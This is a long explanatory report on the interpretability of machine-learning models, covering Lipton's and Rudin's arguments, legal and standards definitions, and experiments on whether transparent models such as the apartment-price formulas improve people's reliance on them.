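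With a printout of the ten-question tree, the loan officer Marek could trace Ana's path in about a minute. Reading all 1,024 leaves at ten seconds each would take him nearly three hours, and he would still have to work out how the tree behaves as a whole. Tracing one path is enough to predict one output, but the pneumonia researchers needed to see the whole model because they were looking for dangerous patterns without knowing where to look. In a tree of this size, a question about asthma could appear in dozens of branches and have a different effect in each.

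Rudin describes a credit model that makes use of the difference. It refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, for example "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The full list may be several pages long, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition she met, because that condition alone would be enough for a refusal. Approvals are harder to check by hand, because an officer would have to go through the whole list and confirm that no condition applied.

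Lipton's point that a linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network also depends on size. A linear model that classifies messages by their words may have 10,000 weights, one per word. A small network that scores loan applicants might need only eleven numbers. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and, in a common design, passes on the total only if it is above zero. Suppose one unit computes income (in hundreds of dollars) minus 10, and another computes 10 × late payments − 2 × years in the job. The output is 50 + 1.5 × the first unit − the second. For Ana, the units give 10 and 2, so the output is 50 + 15 − 2 = 63. Marek could do that sum by hand. Lipton doesn't suggest that typical networks are like this one.

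Decomposability concerns the parts. Every input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, as the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model did. Lipton warns that even readable parts can mislead, because a weight depends on which other features are in the model. His example is the link between vaccination and flu. Imagine 100 old people, 80 of them vaccinated, and 100 young people, 20 of them vaccinated:

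| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Young | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people do better in both age groups but worse overall, because most of them are old. A model that predicts flu without age as a feature would give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader might conclude that the vaccine causes flu. Including age makes the weight negative.

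Algorithmic transparency concerns training, the process that sets the weights. Lipton notes that mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers of units. Rudin adds, however, that when a linear model's features are strongly correlated, very different sets of weights can perform equally well. Lipton also remarks that people have none of these three kinds of transparency.

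Lipton adds that linear models often need elaborate, hand-built features to match a deep network's accuracy, and those features can be harder to understand than the raw data the network uses.

### Explaining a black box or avoiding it

Post-hoc explanation, which Lipton treats as a separate route to interpretability, leaves the model unchanged. LIME is one example. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, find similar past cases, or train a second model to put reasons into words. These methods can be used without giving up an accurate model, but the reasons they produce may be plausible and false. Lipton compares such reasons to the explanations of admissions officers who attribute their decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis is race or gender.

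Rudin thinks that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable to begin with instead of explaining black boxes, because the explanation of an interpretable model is the model's own calculation. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent model and the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

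This argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, which is what Rudin means by "explanation", and weaker against partial statements. When the bank tells Carla that her late payments lowered her score by 20 points, the statement is true of the formula, although nobody could rebuild the formula from it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without describing the whole model, and they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

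Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that race mattered in the imitation, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that the imitation may have relied on race even if COMPAS doesn't, since race is correlated with age and criminal history.

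COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs, which clerks can mistype. With an error rate of 1% per input, the chance of at least one error in a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For comparison, Rudin gives the complete text of a model that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
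- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS finds such a list by minimizing the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or income, though many researchers believe it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and she gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. She conjectures that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and that a large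 set of good models probably includes a simple one. This argument is weaker for images and sound, where she grants that the choice of algorithm matters more. The readable pneumonia model, which beat the random forest, fits her view.

Rudin also makes a claim about how judges rely on COMPAS. The model does not account for how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. Rudin argues that if they could see the formula, they would know to consider the crime's seriousness themselves. At the bank, the printed card gave Marek the same chance to notice what the formula left out, but he missed the plant's closure. Rudin's evidence is about models, not judges, so experiments are needed to find out whether people notice such gaps.

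### Three ways to test interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They defined it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and argued that it is needed when people cannot write down everything they want from a system. The designers of a program for controlling cholesterol may forget that patients don't always take their pills. The pneumonia models had a similar gap, because their task was to predict death and nobody had specified what care the patients would receive. Software that sorts letters by postal code can do without interpretability because mistakes do little harm, and so can a system for avoiding aircraft collisions, because engineers have studied and tested the problem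 thoroughly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation:

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The real users, doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without an explanation |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people, doing a simplified task | People use an explanation to predict a model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A researcher counts the leaves of a tree |

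The first level gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing a program's explanations with those of human experts. The second level includes simulation tests, in which people predict a model's output or identify a change to the input that would alter it. The third level uses a numerical measure as a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly after experiments with people have validated the measure.

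According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language, researchers rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation because it takes so long and each result applies to only one use. The survey also defines the third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, as checking whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, which is called faithfulness. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, it was a stand-in for the quality of an explanation in general. A perfectly faithful explanation can be too long for anyone to read, so a good result in one sense is weak evidence of a good result in the other.

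Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, evaluated models without human participants. This let them compare nine regression methods and seven classification methods, all supposedly interpretable, on 216 real datasets, a scale that no experiment with people could match. Two flexible methods came out ahead fairly consistently for regression, but no stable ranking emerged for classification. The methods designed most strongly to keep models small took much longer to train. But Billa and colleagues measured interpretability only by proxies such as tree size, and they concede that nobody can objectively compare it between different types of model.

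### Do the three kinds of transparency nest?

Lipton lists simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency side by side. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) nest them in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If they are right, a researcher who shows that people can predict a model's output has also shown that those people understand its parts.

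A small change to the bank's formula makes a counterexample. Suppose the vendor hides the names of the features, and the card reads:

estimate = 50 + A + 3 × B − 10 × C

Ana's file shows A = 20, B = 4 and C = 1. Marek can still work out her score, 72, and everyone else's. But he does not know what C is, so he cannot say why Ana lost ten points. By Lipton's definitions, the model is simulatable but not decomposable, because decomposability requires each input to make sense by itself, which rules out anonymous features.

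The eleven-number network is a counterexample to the other half of the claim, because it is simulatable without being algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. Marek can calculate its output by hand, but its training may settle on different weights depending on where it starts, with no guarantee that they are the best ones. The 10,000-word linear model is algorithmically transparent but not simulatable. Its training is well understood and each weight corresponds to a familiar word, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind.

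Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could defend the nesting by appealing to their definitions, but they don't use them consistently. They say a simulatable regression model must have features that people can read, which would rule out the card with A, B and C. They also describe algorithmic transparency mainly as understanding how a model gets from its input to its output, and less as a fact about training. With those meanings, the nesting follows almost by definition. When they discuss linear regression, however, they tie decomposability to understandable features and simulatability to a small enough model, which are separate conditions.

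The counterexample holds if simulatability is measured as the ability to work out a model's output, because people can do well on such a test without knowing what the features mean.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also improve on Lipton's list by describing how a model loses transparency as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a huge one with complicated features is at best algorithmically transparent. Billa and colleagues instead give each type of model one main label. They class decision trees as simulatable and linear regression as decomposable, so a tree with four leaves has the same label as one with 1,024.

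### Definitions in standards and law

Writers on policy disagree about the terms at least as much as computer scientists do. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms and as parts of transparency, but cite others who make transparency a part of explainability. They also note that transparency can mean simply releasing information, whether or not anyone can understand it.

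The US standards agency NIST has changed its definitions. In a draft, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to judge compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how the system operates, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) matched each term to a question it can answer: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system made a decision (explainability), and why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user (interpretability).

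In Carla's case, the first answer is that the model scored her at 48 and the bank refused her. The second is the sum 50 + 15 + 3 − 20. The third is that the model predicts about 48 in 100 applicants like her will repay, too few for the bank, and that her late payments lowered the figure most. What NIST calls explainability is thus close to what Lipton calls transparency.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) also repeats part of the assumed chain, stating that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding. A few sentences later it warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, so the added confidence could be misplaced. Companies follow the framework voluntarily, and NIST is now revising it.

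ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI vocabulary, defines a system as transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the people concerned. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. Under this standard, explainability answers the question "why?", whereas NIST assigns that question to interpretability. A company's promise of "explainable AI" may therefore mean different things under the two documents.

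Article 13 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

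These articles come close to requiring appropriate reliance, but they set no test for it. A provider doesn't have to show that users reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Rudin had raised a similar problem with the EU's data protection law, which didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

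## Do people use a transparent model better? The apartment-price experiments, 2018 to 2021

Rules like those in the AI Act make most sense if people who can see how a model works use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, first described in 2018 and published in final form in 2021. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected any data.

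### Interpretability as a latent property

The researchers treat interpretability as a latent property, meaning one that nobody can change or observe directly. Physical fitness is similar, since a coach can influence it only through things like how much an athlete trains, and can assess it only through things like how fast she runs.

Researchers can vary the likely causes of interpretability, such as the number of features, whether the weights are visible, or the layout of the screen, and measure its likely effects. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose three effects: how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow the model when they would benefit from doing so, and how well they notice and correct its mistakes. A single cause may improve one of these and worsen another, so researchers need to test each one separately. On this view, establishing that a model is interpretable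 requires observing how people behave when they use it, as well as any inspection of the model itself.

In an early abstract, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues called the second outcome "trust in model predictions". In the 2021 paper, they described it as following the predictions, which this report calls reliance. The later description is more accurate because the experiments measured what people did with the model's predictions.

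### Four presentations of the same predictions

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They had help from a linear regression model that the researchers had fitted to sales from 2013 to 2015:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

Some participants saw this two-feature model. Others saw an eight-feature model that also used the number of bedrooms, total rooms and days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers kept the weights for bathrooms and floor area the same in both models. They picked ordinary apartments for which the two models' predictions agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

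Each model had a clear version that showed its weights on the screen and a black-box version that did not. This made four groups, and participants were assigned to them at random. All four groups saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation could explain a difference in their behaviour. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, including those the two-feature model did not use. A fifth group had no model.

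Participants first practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each one. They then went through twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated three quantities from the answers:

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

deviation = |m − uₐ|

prediction error = |a − uₐ|

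Here m is the model's prediction, uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction, uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price, and a is the actual price.

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet, and had sold for $925,000. The two-feature model gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1,000,000. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $800,000, sees the real prediction, and settles on $900,000 as her own estimate of the price. Her simulation error is $200,000, her deviation is $100,000 and her prediction error is $25,000. She was right to deviate, because the rounded prediction was $75,000 too high. Most deviations made estimates worse, however, so a small average deviation is a good sign on ordinary apartments, though a large one is better on an apartment that the model badly misprices.

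### Easier to predict, but followed no more closely

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from the United States, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. These are the average errors and deviations for the ten ordinary test apartments:

| | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
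| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output best (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). Here t is the difference divided by its standard error, the number in brackets reflects the sample size, and p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect.

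Visible weights alone did not help people predict a model's output. The group that saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than every other group, including the one that saw the same model as a black box. This fits Lipton's point that a linear model becomes less transparent as it grows, and eight features were enough for the effect to appear.

The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). They had planned the sample to detect a gap of $50,000, and the observed gap was about $4,000 in the opposite direction from their prediction. So the clear model probably did not make people follow it much more closely, although the experiment could have missed a small increase.

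All four groups with a model did much better than the group without one. But the two-feature model's errors on these ten apartments averaged about $178,000, less than those of any group, so participants would have done better by copying its prediction every time. They relied on the model too little, even when they could see how it worked.

People with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001), but they did not follow its predictions more closely. If confidence is a rough measure of trust, transparency raised trust here without raising reliance. The difference in confidence was small, and it did not reappear in the second experiment (t(594) = 1.03, p = 0.303).

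### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which inflated the predictions because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000. It has no true price, but the researchers were sure the prediction was far too high.

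The researchers expected people who could see the formula to be better at catching these mistakes. But for the three-bathroom apartment, participants with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than participants with a black box did (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003, where F is a statistic like t that can also compare more than two groups).

For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ in how far they deviated from the model, but people with a clear model gave estimates further from the actual price (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). This is possible because deviation, like weight of advice, does not show whether an estimate is above or below the model's, and only estimates below it could be closer to the actual price. People with no model gave the most accurate estimates for this apartment.

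Manhattan apartment prices are unusually high, and participants may not have known how to judge them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical US prices. The results were similar. The clear two-feature model was the easiest to predict (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001), but people followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). People with a clear model also corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people with a black box did (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

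### Asking for an estimate first

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, then priced them again with the model's predictions. The experiment measured weight of advice as well as deviation, to distinguish people who moved towards the model's prediction from people who had started near it.

The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, which was not a significant difference (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Another group saw the black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

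That comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the weights. Supplementary analyses by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate the two. Both clear models had a weight of advice of 0.64, against 0.55 and 0.60 for the black boxes, so visible weights made people rely on the model somewhat more (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001). In the first experiment, the same kind of analysis showed that people relied on the clear models less, deviating from them by about $12,000 more than from the black boxes on ordinary apartments (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). Transparency therefore had small effects on reliance, and their direction changed with the procedure.

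In the third experiment, surprisingly, people with a clear model were no longer worse than the others at correcting the price of either unusual apartment (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337 for two bathrooms; t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 for three).

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the harm had disappeared. One is information overload. A screen full of weights and sums may distract people from the apartment itself, so they miss the three bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants studied each apartment before any weights appeared.

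The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a recently seen number. In the first two experiments, participants set their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. People who could see the formula guessed the prediction well, but for the three-bathroom apartment that prediction was too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor.

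The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, tested the overload account. The researchers used only the two-feature model and removed the anchor by no longer asking people to guess its prediction. Half the participants saw a warning beside each unusual apartment that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was out of the ordinary. Besides the three-bathroom apartment from before, there was an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. These were the average estimates:

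| | Clear model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices (t(393) = −3.65 for the larger apartment and t(395) = −3.51 for the smaller, both p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the difference. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment (t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996). For the smaller one, it shrank to about $50,000 and was no longer significant (t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101).

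These results fit the overload account but don't prove it. Nobody recorded where participants looked or asked them what they had noticed. The warning also asked people to take the layout into account in their estimates, which may have led both groups to cut their prices whether or not they had already noticed the layout. The transparent display adds only two weights, a constant and a little arithmetic, which seems too little to overload people. Perhaps people who saw the sum took it as a good reason for the price and stopped looking for reasons against it, which a warning could also correct. The poor results of the clear eight-feature model in the first two experiments favour overload, since that screen was the most crowded, but the researchers only looked for this pattern afterwards.

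They recommend flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks to see them. The fourth experiment directly supports flagging unusual cases, and the third gives some indirect support for asking people for their own estimate first. None of the four experiments tested hiding the internals until someone asks.

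### How far the results reach

The participants were members of the public who earned a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, however accurate their estimates were. An estate agent with a commission at stake might pay more attention to the number of bathrooms. Expertise does not guarantee careful use, however. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for interpreting models.

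Making the two- and eight-feature models predict the same prices allowed a controlled comparison, but it removed the accuracy advantage that a complex model has in fields such as image recognition. The two-feature model may also have looked crude to people who could see six facts it didn't use. The eight-feature model gave total rooms a negative weight, which may have looked like a mistake.

The evidence on detecting mistakes is the narrowest, because it comes from three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and the models overpriced all three for the same reason. With thousands of participants, the effect is very likely real for the three-bathroom apartment, but it may not hold for other kinds of mistake, such as failing to account for a leaking roof.

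Transparency helped the researchers design the experiments. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and came up with the unusual apartments from there. As in the pneumonia project, people with time to study the whole model found its flaw, but the same weights may distract someone pricing a single apartment.

The results also count somewhat against the idea that interpretability is a single latent property. Making the two-feature model clear helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. If both outcomes reflect interpretability, the model became both more and less interpretable. It may be simpler to speak of several abilities and name the one a design is meant to improve.

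### Other tasks and other models

In most later experiments, showing people how a model works also did little to make them use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model had one curve per feature, like the readable pneumonia model, and was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy, unlike those in the apartment experiments.

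Most participants had to decide once, before making 20 predictions, whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = 0.724). Letting participants adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share much more, from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, 108.8 bicycles compared with 115.9, but this could be chance (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. They showed the curves only once, before the choice, so participants may have paid them little attention.

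Some evidence suggests that people care more about a model's record than about its interpretability. In an interactive prediction task, *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?* found no robust gain in trust from interpretability, but a larger and more reliable effect from telling people how the predictions had turned out. This could help explain why the presentation made so little difference to reliance in the first two apartment experiments, where participants with a model first compared its predictions with the real prices of ten practice apartments. It does not explain the third experiment, whose participants practised without the model.

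The apartment experiments left open how much reliance on a model is reasonable given what a person already believes. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) addressed this question in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* by controlling for participants' prior beliefs and comparing their decisions with a standard of rational behaviour. They found that interpretable models could lead to over-reliance, and that the amount varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

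People can behave differently with the same model when it is presented in a different form. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least two of three problems: a late payment, a new job and a low income. It can write this as a score, with one point per problem and a refusal at two points, or it can list the three pairs of problems that lead to a refusal. Both versions always give the same answer. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, compared these two forms and found that people relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using weights that were not whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the list, so a tidy score may look more trustworthy than it is.

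### Professionals and experts

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were employees who decide how many products to send to each shop. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of the decisions came with advice from a simple formula, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. The other half came with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

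The employees accepted the simple formula's advice less often, although the two algorithms performed similarly. Overruling it led to more empty shelves and lower sales. In interviews, employees told stories about why the formula had produced a particular number, and these stories gave them grounds to reject the number. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", meaning that people reject advice because they think they understand a complex process better than they do.

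In the apartment experiments, people who saw a clear model failed to correct its bad advice, whereas Tapestry's staff changed advice that was already good. The field experiment at Tapestry can't isolate the effect of transparency as cleanly, because the two algorithms used different data and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex one. The researchers think this knowledge made employees readier to accept that algorithm.

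Experts can also learn how a model works and still prefer their own judgment. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that first estimate concepts with familiar names and then use them to make a prediction. A program that identifies birds, for instance, might first estimate wing colour. Users can change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. Experts did this about as often to explore the model as to correct it, and less often as time went on, which suggests that they were learning how it behaved. Yet they reported giving little weight to its predictions.

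*Neural Transparency* (2025) gave ordinary users a picture of how a chatbot's standing instructions changed activity inside its language model. Users trusted the chatbot more after using the picture, but were no more confident that they could predict what it would do. The study's interpretation is that seeing a measurable process reassured people without giving them an inflated sense of control. The same picture might reassure people just as much about a bad chatbot.

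## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations, 2019 to 2026

Participants in the apartment experiments could have worked out the clear model's predictions with a calculator, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. Researchers therefore began to use simulatability to judge explanations as well as models. They give people an explanation of a network's behaviour and check whether it improves their predictions of the network's outputs.

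### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The loan officer Marek does this when he reads the bank's card and Ana's file and concludes that the model will give her 72.

In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and has to say what must change for the model to produce a different one. Carla scored 48 and needed 60. If the bank explains that each late payment lowered her score by ten points, she can work out that one fewer would raise it to 58, still too low, and that having no late payments would raise it to 68, which is enough.

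Most later researchers use a variant from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), in which the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the model's output. For example, the researcher might ask whether the model would lend to Carla if she had no late payments. This is easier to run on a large scale because participants don't have to invent their own changes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also list a test that is easier to run, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. This test measures which explanations people prefer. Two later experiments found no sign that the explanations people prefer are the ones that help them predict a model's behaviour.

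### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability in Lipton's original sense, a person's ability to carry out a model's calculation. They compared types of model rather than explanations. The 1,000 participants, recruited online, ran decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand. The features were meaningless and had names such as a and b, so participants could not draw on outside knowledge.

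Participants followed a decision tree as a flow chart. For a logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and typing a final formula into a search engine. A neural network required a page of these calculations for each layer. Participants were then given a slightly different input, for example with a = −89 instead of a = −85, and had to give the model's answer for it. They could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for new ones. Half of these changes altered the model's answer.

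Slack and colleagues measured difficulty by counting the operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that a model performs on a given input. The count can vary between inputs to the same model. In one example tree, an input that needs five questions takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and the largest neural networks were too difficult for them. The results fit the common view that trees and logistic regressions are easier to interpret than neural networks, and suggest that the amount of arithmetic is a large part of the reason.

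The researchers treat these tasks as a minimum requirement. A defence lawyer who can't reproduce a client's risk score, or work out how a small change would affect it, can hardly challenge it. But people could do the tasks even if the features meant nothing, so success doesn't prove that they understand why a model gives its answers.

### Five ways of explaining a neural network

Hase and Bansal wanted to know whether explanations help people predict a neural network without doing its arithmetic. One of their networks judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

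| Method | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| LIME | The five most important words or features, with their weights |
| Anchor | A rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same |
| Prototype | The known case that the model treats as most similar |
| Decision boundary | A series of small changes that ends in the opposite prediction |
| Composite | A combination of the other four |

Earlier tests were often too easy. LIME, for example, displays the model's output, so anyone can "predict" a case that LIME has just explained. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. They also recorded how well each person predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanations, and required an answer to every question.

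Finally, they chose the test cases so that the model was right on half of them. The film-review network was right 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample a participant could have predicted 81% of its outputs by judging the reviews correctly, without learning anything about the network. On the balanced sample, a participant who did this would predict only 50%.

For forward simulation, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted the model's output for an edited version of a case, first without and then with an explanation of its prediction for the original.

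Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points (p = 0.014), and prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). No other method improved accuracy significantly, including the composite, which gave people the most to read. Two significant results in 20 comparisons are modest evidence, because about one would be expected by chance at the 0.05 threshold even if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around ten points, so the experiment could also have missed smaller benefits.

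One failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network rated as positive. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", meaning that the prediction will almost certainly stay positive as long as the sentence contains that word. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied, and participants could not tell from it that the prediction would turn negative. An explanation can give a sufficient reason for an output and still leave people unable to say what would change it.

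Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, but higher ratings were not clearly associated with better predictions. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Understandable parts inside language models

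Slack's participants struggled with the largest networks they were given, though all of the networks were very small. A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word or piece of a word. A person doing one of these operations per second would need about 500 years to produce a single word or piece of a word.

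Researchers have instead tried to find parts inside language models that people can understand, which amounts to looking for Lipton's decomposability on a very large scale. Each layer of a language model passes information to the next as activations, which are long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one of these lists as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is active. With enough labelled patterns, and an account of how they interact, people might read a language model the way doctors read the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model.

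Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but has found this difficult to achieve. Over the previous year, the team moved towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

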